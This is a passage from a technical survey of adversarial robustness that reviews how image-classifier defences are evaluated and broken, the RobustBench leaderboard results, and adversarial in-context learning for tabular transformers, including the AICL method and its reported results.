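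After the standard attack, the tester adds steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) did this for a defence they had already attacked with 100 PGD steps. Using 200 steps and ten restarts lowered its accuracy by only one more point, which suggests that the search had nearly converged. For some other defences, restarts alone lower accuracy by 10 points or more. But more steps don't help much if the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein found that the loss under fixed-step PGD usually levels off after a few iterations, so a test with 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than one with 50.

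Gradient-free and transfer attacks come next, in case the gradients are misleading. Square Attack is already part of AutoAttack, but a longer run may find more, and some attacks need only the predicted label. Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. Transfer attacks take little compute but are weaker. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

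The last test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the finished defence. Two techniques are common. If part of the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker runs it normally in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws at each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

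The attacker also needs a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to succeeding. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence that trains a separate detector for each class and predicts the class whose detector scores highest. The defence's developers had tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong detectors. But an attack can do that by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others, which lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

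If the developer then patches the defence, evaluators have to adapt their attack again. A plain adversarially trained network needs less of this work because its defence is entirely in its weights, and PGD on the network already attacks all of it.

### Warning signs of false robustness

A defence can stop gradient-based attacks without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose it rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before classification. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move, but a slightly larger change pushes pixels to the next level and can still fool the classifier. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's design causes it, whether through operations with no useful gradient, through randomness, or through computations so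 deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They list five signs:

- FGSM fools more images than PGD. PGD should do at least as well, and if it doesn't, its search is probably stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has and more.
- Accuracy stays above zero at an unlimited budget. Such an attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so any remaining accuracy comes from a failure of the attack.
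- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget does not produce many more successes.

Tramèr and colleagues' case studies add other warning signs. One is an adaptive attack that does no better than an attack that ignores the defence. Another is a large gap between an attack's success rates with two standard losses. In one paper, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss based on the gap between scores, because the attack code had left out the sign function. In another case, a randomised classifier misclassified an unmodified image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could beat it by submitting the same image repeatedly.

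A defence can also fail even though its developers' evaluation showed no obvious problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested one such detector, which compares a network's scores on an image with its scores after adding noise. Its developers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues perturbed each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, while keeping the result stable under noise. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

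### How the default was earned

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six completely. The seventh, which used an image generator to clean up MNIST digits, still had 55% accuracy. The other two papers used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't push accuracy below what the papers claimed. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, whose CIFAR10 network still had 47% accuracy at ε = 8. The other trained on examples transferred from an earlier network and claimed only 16% at about ε = 4, where the Mądry method had over 70%.

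Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that failed, shows why combining a new idea with adversarial training can backfire. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers reported 80% accuracy at ε = 8 when they also trained on adversarial examples. But perturbations made for an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%, which was one of the warning signs above. Because the network had trained against a weak attack, a stronger one, BPDA, lowered accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

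The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all thirteen of the later defences they examined, using existing techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence. Others had used attacks that optimised the wrong loss, took too few steps or failed to average over the defence's randomness.

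Three of the thirteen defences included adversarial training but were less robust than adversarial training alone. One was the set of class detectors described above. Another, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. An attack that averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions lowered its accuracy from 50% to 32%, while the same network with ordinary adversarial training had over 40%. The third, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero to make the loss surface jagged. Its reported accuracy was 50.0%, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 nearby points at each of 100 steps (two million gradients per image).

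They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so this is not a random sample, and Mądry was one of the study's four authors. Croce and Hein provide a useful check because they applied the same automated test to everyone. AutoAttack gave a lower score than the original paper for 48 of 49 non-random models. The drop was over 10 points for 13 of them and over 30 points for eight. It also lowered the scores of all nine randomised models, seven of them by more than 10 points. These are some of their CIFAR10 results at a budget of about 8:

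| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| PGD training, stopped early (Rice and colleagues) | 58% | 53.4% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Free training | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| Fast training | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.4% |

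The first five lost 3 to 5 points, so it is reasonable to subtract about that much from any score that rests on PGD alone. The last three also have "adversarial training" in their names and reported higher scores than nearly all the others, but they ended up well below the 2017 network. All three scored at least 59% under APGD on cross-entropy but fell below 38% under the DLR version. Training on perturbed images therefore does not guarantee robustness against a different attack.

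PGD training has succeeded partly because its gradients remain useful. Attacks on the 2017 CIFAR10 network succeed about half the time, which would be unlikely if the gradients were misleading. Mądry and colleagues had also already run all five of the checks that Athalye and colleagues later listed. Mądry and colleagues made modest claims, while many of the researchers whose defences failed had promised more with less computation.

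AutoAttack can miss weaknesses too. It was tried on four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked by hand, and it only partly broke two that they broke completely. It also can't run directly on defences that reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them.

The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study came from training for provable guarantees, not from adversarial training. It had 94.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3 and a proven minimum of 93.3%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The 2017 PGD-trained network had 88.5%. On CIFAR10 with larger budgets, however, provable methods were not competitive.

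*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) calls adversarial training the "de facto standard" because most alternatives turned out to offer only spurious robustness. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) still ranks it among the most reliable defences.

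### Where the scores stand

RobustBench ranks published models by the best known estimate of their robust accuracy. It uses AutoAttack by default and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. To enter, a model generally must have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

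The table below shows progress on CIFAR10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8. In a name such as WideResNet-94-16, the first number is the number of layers and the second is how many times wider they are than in the basic design.

| Training | Architecture | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD training, 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| With unlabelled images, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
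| Larger network and extra images, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| With images from a better generator, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Scaling study, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues. Their network has the highest score, 73.7%, among the models that Croce and colleagues offer for download. A network of the same size with a modification called MeanSparse scores 73.1%. The newest models in that collection date from 2024, and the full leaderboard lists a few models that the collection doesn't include, so 73.7% may no longer be the record.

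Results in the same collection suggest, roughly, that more of the progress came from data than from network size. In 2020, extra images raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.1% to 65.9%. On the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, from late that year, the network with extra images ranked first and the one without ranked sixth. With the 2023 generator, going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, which has roughly seven times as many weights, added only 3.4 points. In the scaling study, the larger of the two networks was 2.1 points ahead of the smaller. Data helps small networks as well. An 18-layer network trained with generated images reached 58.5%, more than the much larger network that Rice and colleagues had trained without them.

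Clean accuracy has recovered too. The 2024 leader is only about one point behind the ordinary network in the table. Another entry, which combines an ordinary classifier with a robust one, has 95.2% clean accuracy, slightly above the ordinary network, and 69.7% robust accuracy. The trade-off, which lowered the 2017 network's clean accuracy by about 8 points, is now much smaller on CIFAR10, but reducing it took far more data and larger networks.

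Robust accuracy is still well below ordinary accuracy. Even the 2024 leader misclassifies about one test image in four when an attacker can shift each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. Robustness is harder to achieve on larger images with more classes. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 had 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% robust accuracy, even though the maximum shift was half that used for CIFAR10.

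### What the default does not cover

All of these scores are for one norm and one budget. Athalye and colleagues caution that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other norms. RobustBench has a separate ranking for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets each allow some changes that the other forbids, so a score under one can't replace a score under the other.

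Scores don't carry over to larger budgets either: the 2017 MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply. A developer who expects a stronger attacker has to train and test at a larger budget.

Some changes to an image are too large for a small norm budget, even when nobody chose them to cause harm. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training does help when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption, but for a camera system on foggy roads, accuracy in fog matters more than that average.

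*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which studies attacks on systems that handle both images and text, takes a similar view. It describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, but poor at transferring to other kinds of attack and hard to scale to large models. It concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness to the range of attacks that deployed systems face.

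## What it means for an in-context method to match adversarial training

Whether an in-context method matches adversarial training depends on what the attacker may change and which model the method is measured against. Papers on in-context robustness differ on both points, so their results can't be compared directly.

### What is trained and what is attacked

Write $C$ for the demonstrations and $f_\theta(C,x)$ for the model's prediction on a query $x$. Adversarial pretraining trains the weights before the model meets the task at hand. On each of many training tasks, it gives the model clean demonstrations, perturbs the query and updates the weights:

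$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L\big(f_\theta(C,x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Kumano and colleagues study this approach, as does Kumano in the later paper. On a new task the model needs only ordinary demonstrations.

Kumano and colleagues also explain why a linear classifier can't be trained to be robust on one task and then reused on another. In their training tasks, one entry of the input equals the label, +1 or −1, and every other entry is weak, say between 0 and 0.1 times the label. Adversarial training on one task with ε = 0.1 produces a classifier that uses only the strong entry. On another task the strong entry is in a different position, so the entry this classifier uses has magnitude at most 0.1, and the attacker can always cancel it. An in-context model could do better because the demonstrations show where the strong entry is.

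Another approach leaves the weights alone and changes the context. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, do this for transformers that classify rows of a table from labelled rows in the context. Their adversarial in-context learning looks for a perturbed context $C'$, with the labels unchanged, that makes predictions on attacked queries more reliable:

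$$\min_{C'}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L\big(f_\theta(C',x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

This search has to run again for every task, and Djilani and colleagues report that it takes about as long as adversarially fine-tuning the weights.

In the remaining methods, the attacker edits the prompt itself. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) calls this a hijacking attack, which aims to force a particular output. The defence is to train the weights on manipulated prompts during pretraining or fine-tuning.

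In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker changes the test input and leaves the training data alone. Among in-context methods, only those that defend against an attacked query face the same kind of attacker. Editing the demonstrations is more like tampering with the training data. If a shop sorts its reviews with a prompt like the one in the first section, the model may withstand a customer who attacks the query by wording a complaint to mislead it, yet fail completely against an intruder who swaps the labelled examples in the context.

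### Three meanings of "matches"

The easiest model to beat is a standard one, trained without attacks. Under a white-box attack its accuracy is usually close to zero, so almost any real robustness beats it. Experiments on robust transfer learning show how little this proves. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, took a network adversarially trained on ImageNet, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on ordinary CIFAR images. They did the same with an ordinary ImageNet network, and also adversarially trained the same architecture directly on the CIFAR images. Accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 5 was:

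| Task | Transfer from an ordinary network | Transfer from a robust network | Adversarial training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.01% | 22.7% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05% | 15.2% | 29.5% |

The robust network's features clearly helped, but they gave at most about half the robustness of adversarial training on the task. Without that comparison in the last column, a paper could have presented the same numbers as a success. Kumano's experiments on photographs omit it and compare an adversarially pretrained transformer only with a standard one.

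Most people would compare an in-context method with per-task adversarial training on the same data and budget. How hard that baseline is to beat depends on the amount of data. Robust learning needs many examples, so adversarial training from scratch on ten images may produce a poor model. An in-context model also uses knowledge from other tasks, so it could do better with few demonstrations and worse with thousands. Shafahi and colleagues saw this reversal when they varied the number of CIFAR-100 images per class. The frozen robust network did best with very few images, but adversarial fine-tuning on the new task gave greater robustness when there were more.

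The robust Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could reach against the stated attacker, even if it were designed with full knowledge of the data distribution. Suppose the input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 around +2 for one class and −2 for the other. Without an attacker, the best classifier checks the sign and is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift the number by 1 in effect moves the two centres to +1 and −1, which lowers this classifier's accuracy to 84.1%. No other classifier does better against this attacker, so the robust Bayes error is 15.9%, and a method with 84.1% robust accuracy cannot be improved further.

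A method that reaches the robust Bayes error does at least as well as per-task adversarial training. Kumano uses this standard in proofs, where the data distribution is known. Nobody knows the robust Bayes error for real photographs. The wide separation between CIFAR10 classes suggests that it could be far below the error of today's best networks, so matching those networks would be a weaker result than matching the Bayes error.

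### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose an in-context method and per-task adversarial training both report 50% robust accuracy. The two figures mean the same thing only if the tests agree on several points:

- The task data. Both methods should get the same labelled examples and face the same choice of classes. Shafahi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two halves of 50 classes, adversarially trained on one half, and retrained the last layer for each half in turn. They averaged the two results and concluded that the transferred classifier matched one adversarially trained on all 100 classes. But robust accuracy was 25.2% on the half used for adversarial training and only 15.9% on the new half, and choosing among 50 classes is easier than choosing among 100.
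- The architecture. A better network can make a worse training method look good. It is also worth adversarially training a copy of the pretrained model on the task, because a network trained from scratch lacks the in-context model's experience of other data.
- The norm, the budget and the quantity that the attacker perturbs. In Kumano's tests on photographs, the attacker changes 256 or 512 summary numbers computed from each image, under an ℓ2 budget. Those scores can't be compared with scores for attacks on pixels.
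- The strength of the attack. Djilani and colleagues tested TabICL, an undefended tabular model, on a dataset of phishing links. It scored 82.9% under a gradient attack and 20.2% when a gradient-free search followed. The gradient attack alone would have made an undefended model look robust.
- Clean accuracy, reported alongside robust accuracy. On a balanced two-class task, a useless classifier that gives every input the same answer also has 50% robust accuracy.
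- The attacker's access to the context. In an in-context method the demonstrations are part of the classifier, much as trained weights are in an ordinary one, so a white-box attacker has to see them.

Djilani and colleagues measured how much hiding the context from an attacker affects accuracy. They attacked TabPFNv2, another undefended tabular model, on a dataset of loan applications. Its accuracy on the class they tracked was 59.6% without an attack. Accuracy fell to 46.0% when the attacker built perturbations using a tenth of the context, to 32.6% using a fresh context drawn from the same training data, and to 9.2% using the exact context. A test that kept the context secret could therefore overstate white-box accuracy fivefold. Secrecy was also an unreliable defence. On a dataset of hospital patients, an attacker with a tenth of the context lowered accuracy to 36.9%, not far above the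 30.8% with all of it.

### Transferring robustness between tasks

Training for robustness once and reusing it is an older idea than the work on transformers. In robust transfer learning, the developer adapts an adversarially trained network to a new task using ordinary examples. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that the adapted network is sometimes about as robust as one adversarially trained from scratch on the new task. The CIFAR results above show that it can also be much less robust.

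Adapting a robust network's weights to a new task can erase its robustness. Shafahi and colleagues transferred a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. With only the last layer retrained, it had 72.1% clean and 17.7% robust accuracy. When they retrained the whole network with almost no penalty for changing its features, clean accuracy rose to 89.1% and robust accuracy fell to 0.6%. A larger penalty gave 79.4% clean and 17.6% robust accuracy. *CARTL* (2021) found that retraining the last few layers could improve both accuracy and robustness, but that retraining more layers raised accuracy further while robustness fell to almost zero. In-context learning avoids this problem, but it still has to learn enough about the new task from the demonstrations.

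### Adversarial querying

Few-shot learning comes closer to the in-context setting. The model receives a small labelled support set and has to classify new queries, and meta-learning trains it on many such tasks so that it adapts well to the next one. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, added an attacker to this training:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(F_{A(\theta,S)},\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\Big].$$

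Here $S$ is the support set, and $A$ is the procedure that adapts the weights θ to it. Each round of adversarial querying adapts the network to a clean support set, perturbs the queries with PGD, and updates θ to lower the loss on the perturbed queries. If a transformer reads $S$ as its context instead of adapting its weights to it, the objective becomes that of adversarial pretraining.

They applied the method to several few-shot learners. ProtoNet averages the features of each class's support images and gives a query the label of the nearest average. It is the closest of these learners to in-context learning because it changes no weights. R2-D2 fits a new last layer with ridge regression, and MAML updates the whole network by gradient descent.

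The main comparison used Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, with five support images per class. The attack was 20-step PGD at ε = 8:

| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| R2-D2, ordinary meta-training | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| R2-D2, last layer fitted to an adversarially trained network | 39.1% | 25.3% |
| ADML, an earlier adversarial version of MAML | 47.8% | 18.5% |
| R2-D2, adversarial querying | 57.9% | 31.5% |

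Adversarial querying beat robust transfer on both measures, and that comparison is fair because the two R2-D2 versions share an architecture. The comparison with ADML is less fair because ADML is built on MAML. When Goldblum and colleagues applied adversarial querying to MAML, its robust accuracy was 23.1%, about 5 points higher than ADML's, and its clean accuracy was 33.5%, about 14 points lower.

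The absolute accuracies are also low. Tasks on this benchmark conventionally have five classes, so giving every image the same label would score 20%, with or without an attack. A robust accuracy of 31.5% is better than that, but not by much. With one support image per class, the four learners trained with adversarial querying had robust accuracies from 17.7% to 20.6%, about what a constant answer would score.

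In the study's closest approximation to per-task adversarial training, Goldblum and colleagues took an ordinarily meta-trained MAML model and used PGD examples when fine-tuning it on the five-image support sets. Its robust accuracy rose only from 0.03% to 1.55%, while its clean accuracy fell from 60.3% to 32.5%. Adversarial querying does much better, but ten gradient steps on five images is a weak version of per-task adversarial training. The result shows that robustness learned on earlier tasks is valuable when data are scarce, but we can't tell from it what would happen with thousands of labelled images.

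The developer attacks only the queries because the loss on perturbed queries measures the goal, accuracy under attack after adaptation, and because perturbing the support images too would double the number of attacks. Attacking both also brought little benefit. On five-image Mini-ImageNet tasks, MAML's robust accuracy was 23.1% with only the queries attacked and 22.6% with both attacked. On Omniglot, a simpler dataset of handwritten characters, attacking both lowered robust accuracy from 95.9% to 77.7%, unless the developer also used adversarial examples when adapting to each new task. These results are encouraging evidence that clean demonstrations can be enough for in-context methods.

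A stronger attack with 20 random restarts reduced the accuracy of R2-D2 with adversarial querying from 31.5% to 30.3%, and that of the transfer version from 25.3% to 19.8%. The study predates AutoAttack, so the true figures may be a few points lower.

### When paying once is cheaper

Even if adversarial pretraining matched per-task adversarial training, it might not save a developer money. Kumano and colleagues expect large companies to do the pretraining and recover the expense through licences or API fees.

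Let standard pretraining cost $P$ and one standard training run on a task cost $c$. With $K = 7$ attack steps, adversarial training needs about eight times as much compute. Adversarial pretraining therefore adds $7P$ to what the company would have spent anyway, and each per-task adversarial run costs $8c$. The two approaches break even after

$$N=\frac{7P}{8c}$$

tasks. If pretraining costs as much as 1,000 task runs, so that $P = 1000c$, the break-even point is 875 tasks. If it costs as much as a million task runs, the break-even point is 875,000.

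The number of attack steps has little effect on the break-even point, because more steps increase the compute needed for both approaches. With $K$ steps, the break-even point is $KP/((K+1)c)$ tasks, which is always between half of $P/c$ and the whole of it. Reducing only the pretraining compute lowers it much more. Goldblum and colleagues found that adversarial querying made an epoch of meta-training 1.4 times as long for ProtoNet, 2.7 times for R2-D2 and 4.7 times for MetaOptNet, another few-shot learner. These are all well below eight, probably in part because the method attacks only the queries. At 2.7 times, adversarial pretraining would add $1.7P$, and the break-even point in the first example would fall from 875 tasks to about 213.

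These figures leave out the compute needed to run the model. An in-context model has to process the demonstrations as well as the query, and it is often much larger than a network trained for one task. Suppose each prediction takes a millionth of $c$ more compute than with the smaller network. At two million predictions per task, the saving drops from $8c$ to $6c$ and the break-even point rises from 875 tasks to 1,167. At eight million predictions per task, the saving is gone and adversarial pretraining never breaks even.

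## Changing the context while the weights stay fixed

Adversarial pretraining builds robustness into the weights before a task arrives, so it can't help a developer who is unable to retrain the model. That developer can still choose what to put in the context before each query. Djilani and colleagues tested this approach most directly, by replacing the weights with the context in the min-max problem.

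### Tabular models and a constrained attack

The experiments used two tabular transformers, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which were trained on large collections of synthetic tables. The context held at most 10,000 labelled rows.

The data came from *TabularBench*, a robustness benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024). LCLD has 1.2 million loans, and the task is to predict which ones (about 20%) the lender will write off as unpaid. URL has 11,430 web addresses, half of them phishing links. WiDS has 91,713 intensive-care patients, and the task is to predict who survives. The rarer outcome makes up 8.6% of cases.

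Rows in a table must follow rules that don't apply to photographs. For example, a web address can't be shorter than the hostname inside it, and an address that contains "http" must contain a slash. A row that breaks a rule is easy to reject, so a useful attack has to follow the rules too. The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) does this in two stages. The first, CAPGD, is a form of PGD that subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken rule and repairs the row after every step. The second, MOEVA, is a gradient-free genetic search that evolves a population of candidate rows, favouring those that cause misclassification, stay close to the original and break few rules.

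The attacker knows the weights and the exact context but can change only the query. Djilani and colleagues built every defence in their study using an attack budget of 0.3, then tested it against a stronger attacker with a budget of 0.5.

### Two versions of the minimisation

Adversarial fine-tuning keeps the context $C$ clean and changes the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L\big(f_\theta(C,x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

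Adversarial in-context learning (AICL) faces the same attacker but, as described earlier, keeps θ fixed and minimises over a perturbed context $C'$ instead.

The two algorithms differ in one line:

```
C' ← C
repeat for up to 20 epochs:
    shuffle the rows and divide them into parts
    for each part P:
        R ← the other parts of C'
        A ← attack on the clean rows of P, with R as the context
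        fine-tuning:  θ ← θ − η · gradient of the loss on A
        AICL:         put A in place of P's rows in C'
```

Both methods split the rows into parts and use each part in turn as a batch of mock queries, with the remaining rows as the context. Fine-tuning then updates the weights, much as Mądry and colleagues do. AICL instead writes the attacked rows back into the context, so the next attack targets a model whose context already includes them. It always perturbs the clean version of a row, because repeated perturbations would eventually take the row outside the budget. AICL used five parts, and a mask set at the start determines which rows it may change.

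### Whether AICL minimises the loss

AICL picks each new context row because the row raises the model's loss as a query, then relies on the transformer to learn something useful from seeing that row with its correct label. It never computes the gradient of the loss under attack with respect to the context rows and steps against it, which would be a direct way to minimise that loss.

A simple in-context model shows why this can work anyway. Suppose the model multiplies each context row by its label (+1 or −1), averages the results and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. Each row has one strong feature, equal to the label, and 1,000 weak features, each equal to 0.06 times the label. The weights are then 1 for the strong feature and 0.06 for each weak one. A clean query has a margin of 1 + 1,000 × 0.06², or 4.6. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.1 can lower the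 margin by 6.1, to −1.5, so the model misclassifies every attacked query.

AICL's first attack moves the weak features of one part from 0.06 to −0.04 times the label. In the context, those rows partly cancel the others, and the model relies less on the weak features. With five parts, the margin under attack changes like this:

| Parts replaced | Strong weight | Weak weight | Margin under attack |
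|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 | −1.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.04 | −0.72 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

The model ends up robust, but AICL has not found the minimum. The best context within the same budget would raise the strong feature to 1.1 and give a margin of 0.99, whereas AICL lowers the feature to 0.9 because lowering it hurts a query. The fourth replacement also makes the model much worse before the fifth repairs it. Replacing all five parts at once would have produced weak weights of −0.04 and wrong answers even on clean queries.

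Djilani and colleagues prove that AICL converges, but their proof assumes that each replacement lowers the loss under attack on average, by an amount that grows with the size of the change. The fourth step in the table breaks that assumption. They defend it by saying that the replacements point on average in a direction that lowers the loss, but they give no figure. They also acknowledge that another assumption, that the loss is smooth, may fail because the network is sometimes numerically unstable. Even if all five of the proof's assumptions held, the theorem would guarantee only convergence to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be a minimum.

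A possible remedy is to test each replacement on held-out rows and keep it only if the loss under attack falls. In the example, this check would end the replacements after the third part, with a margin of 0.85. The published algorithm doesn't include this check, so AICL is better understood as an imitation of the adversarial training loop, with the context serving as the training set and the transformer's fixed computation as the learner.

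### Results for the two defences

The scores below are recall on the positive class, the percentage of positive rows (such as phishing links or unpaid loans) that the model still identifies. Each cell gives recall on clean rows, then under CAPGD, then under the full CAA. Each table row names the attack used to build the defence.

| Model and defence | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, none | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8 |
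| AICL with CAA | 60.4 / 49.3 / 41.2 | 96.2 / 96.1 / 69.4 | 70.7 / 65.7 / 51.5 |
| AICL with CAPGD | 55.8 / 42.0 / 14.7 | 95.6 / 94.7 / 25.9 | 70.7 / 63.7 / 42.5 |
| Fine-tuning with CAA | 62.7 / 20.6 / 12.0 | 97.2 / 51.1 / 31.2 | 73.3 / 38.2 / 31.1 |
| Fine-tuning with CAPGD | 61.6 / 22.3 / 12.8 | 97.1 / 53.2 / 31.8 | 68.7 / 34.2 / 25.7 |
| TabICL, none | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5 |
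| AICL with CAA | 60.3 / 51.2 / 39.6 | 97.3 / 97.0 / 75.6 | 76.2 / 60.0 / 54.7 |
| AICL with CAPGD | 58.8 / 47.1 / 20.8 | 96.4 / 95.8 / 31.0 | 75.5 / 55.5 / 50.3 |
| Fine-tuning with CAA | 54.4 / 22.6 / 20.4 | 96.6 / 80.3 / 22.6 | 71.6 / 44.1 / 32.2 |
| Fine-tuning with CAPGD | 59.2 / 18.4 / 4.3 | 96.7 / 84.8 / 16.8 | 54.6 / 35.2 / 14.8 |

AICL with the full CAA raised recall under attack by 21 to 55 points and lowered clean recall by less than one point. Fine-tuning against the same attack added at most about 10 points. On LCLD, AICL raised TabPFNv2 from 9.0% to 41.2% and TabICL from about 10% to 39.6%. Djilani and colleagues summarise the LCLD gain as a rise from 9.9% to 41.2%, but those two figures come from different models.

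Building the context with CAPGD, the weaker attack, gave a much worse defence. On URL, TabPFNv2 with this context had 94.7% recall under CAPGD but 25.9% under CAA, which was barely above the undefended model and below both fine-tuned versions. Networks trained on FGSM examples failed against PGD in much the same way.

Comparing AICL with fine-tuning is fair because both use the same architecture, rows and attack. Djilani and colleagues suggest that AICL performs better because these models rely more on their context than on their weights for a new task. Fine-tuning may instead have changed the weights too little. Its learning rate was 0.000001, and the AdamW optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update. If fine-tuning also used five parts for 20 epochs, it made 100 updates, and no weight moved by much more than 0.0001. Yet fine-tuning TabICL with CAPGD cut its clean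 recall on WiDS from 75.5% to 54.6%, so even tiny changes can matter. Testing several learning rates would help show which explanation is right.

The attack may also have run for too few iterations. When Djilani and colleagues raised MOEVA's limit from 50 to 200 iterations against the undefended models, recall on URL more than halved. They tested the defences with 100 iterations, so the URL scores for AICL in particular may be too high.

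### Conventional models trained on the task

Djilani and colleagues also compared AICL with five neural networks designed for tables, each adversarially trained in the Mądry style. The table gives clean recall and recall under CAA, before and after each defence:

| Model | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.1 / 0.0 → 70.3 / 63.0 | 94.4 / 10.6 → 95.2 / 52.3 | 77.5 / 60.9 → 78.0 / 66.6 |
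| STG | 66.0 / 52.6 → 16.7 / 13.4 | 93.3 / 56.9 → 94.3 / 89.8 | 77.6 / 63.6 → 62.6 / 45.1 |
| TabNet | 67.5 / 0.3 → 0 / 0 | 93.4 / 9.1 → 99.5 / 91.8 | 79.7 / 5.5 → 98.4 / 58.5 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 / 5.6 → 74.5 / 69.9 | 93.6 / 8.3 → 93.9 / 52.9 | 75.5 / 46.0 → 77.3 / 65.2 |
| VIME | 67.1 / 2.8 → 65.1 / 10.2 | 92.5 / 47.1 → 93.4 / 67.8 | 72.3 / 50.3 → 72.1 / 52.3 |
| TabPFNv2, AICL | 59.7 / 9.0 → 60.4 / 41.2 | 97.1 / 25.2 → 96.2 / 69.4 | 70.7 / 30.8 → 70.7 / 51.5 |
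| TabICL, AICL | 59.6 / 10.2 → 60.3 / 39.6 | 96.7 / 20.2 → 97.3 / 75.6 | 75.5 / 30.5 → 76.2 / 54.7 |

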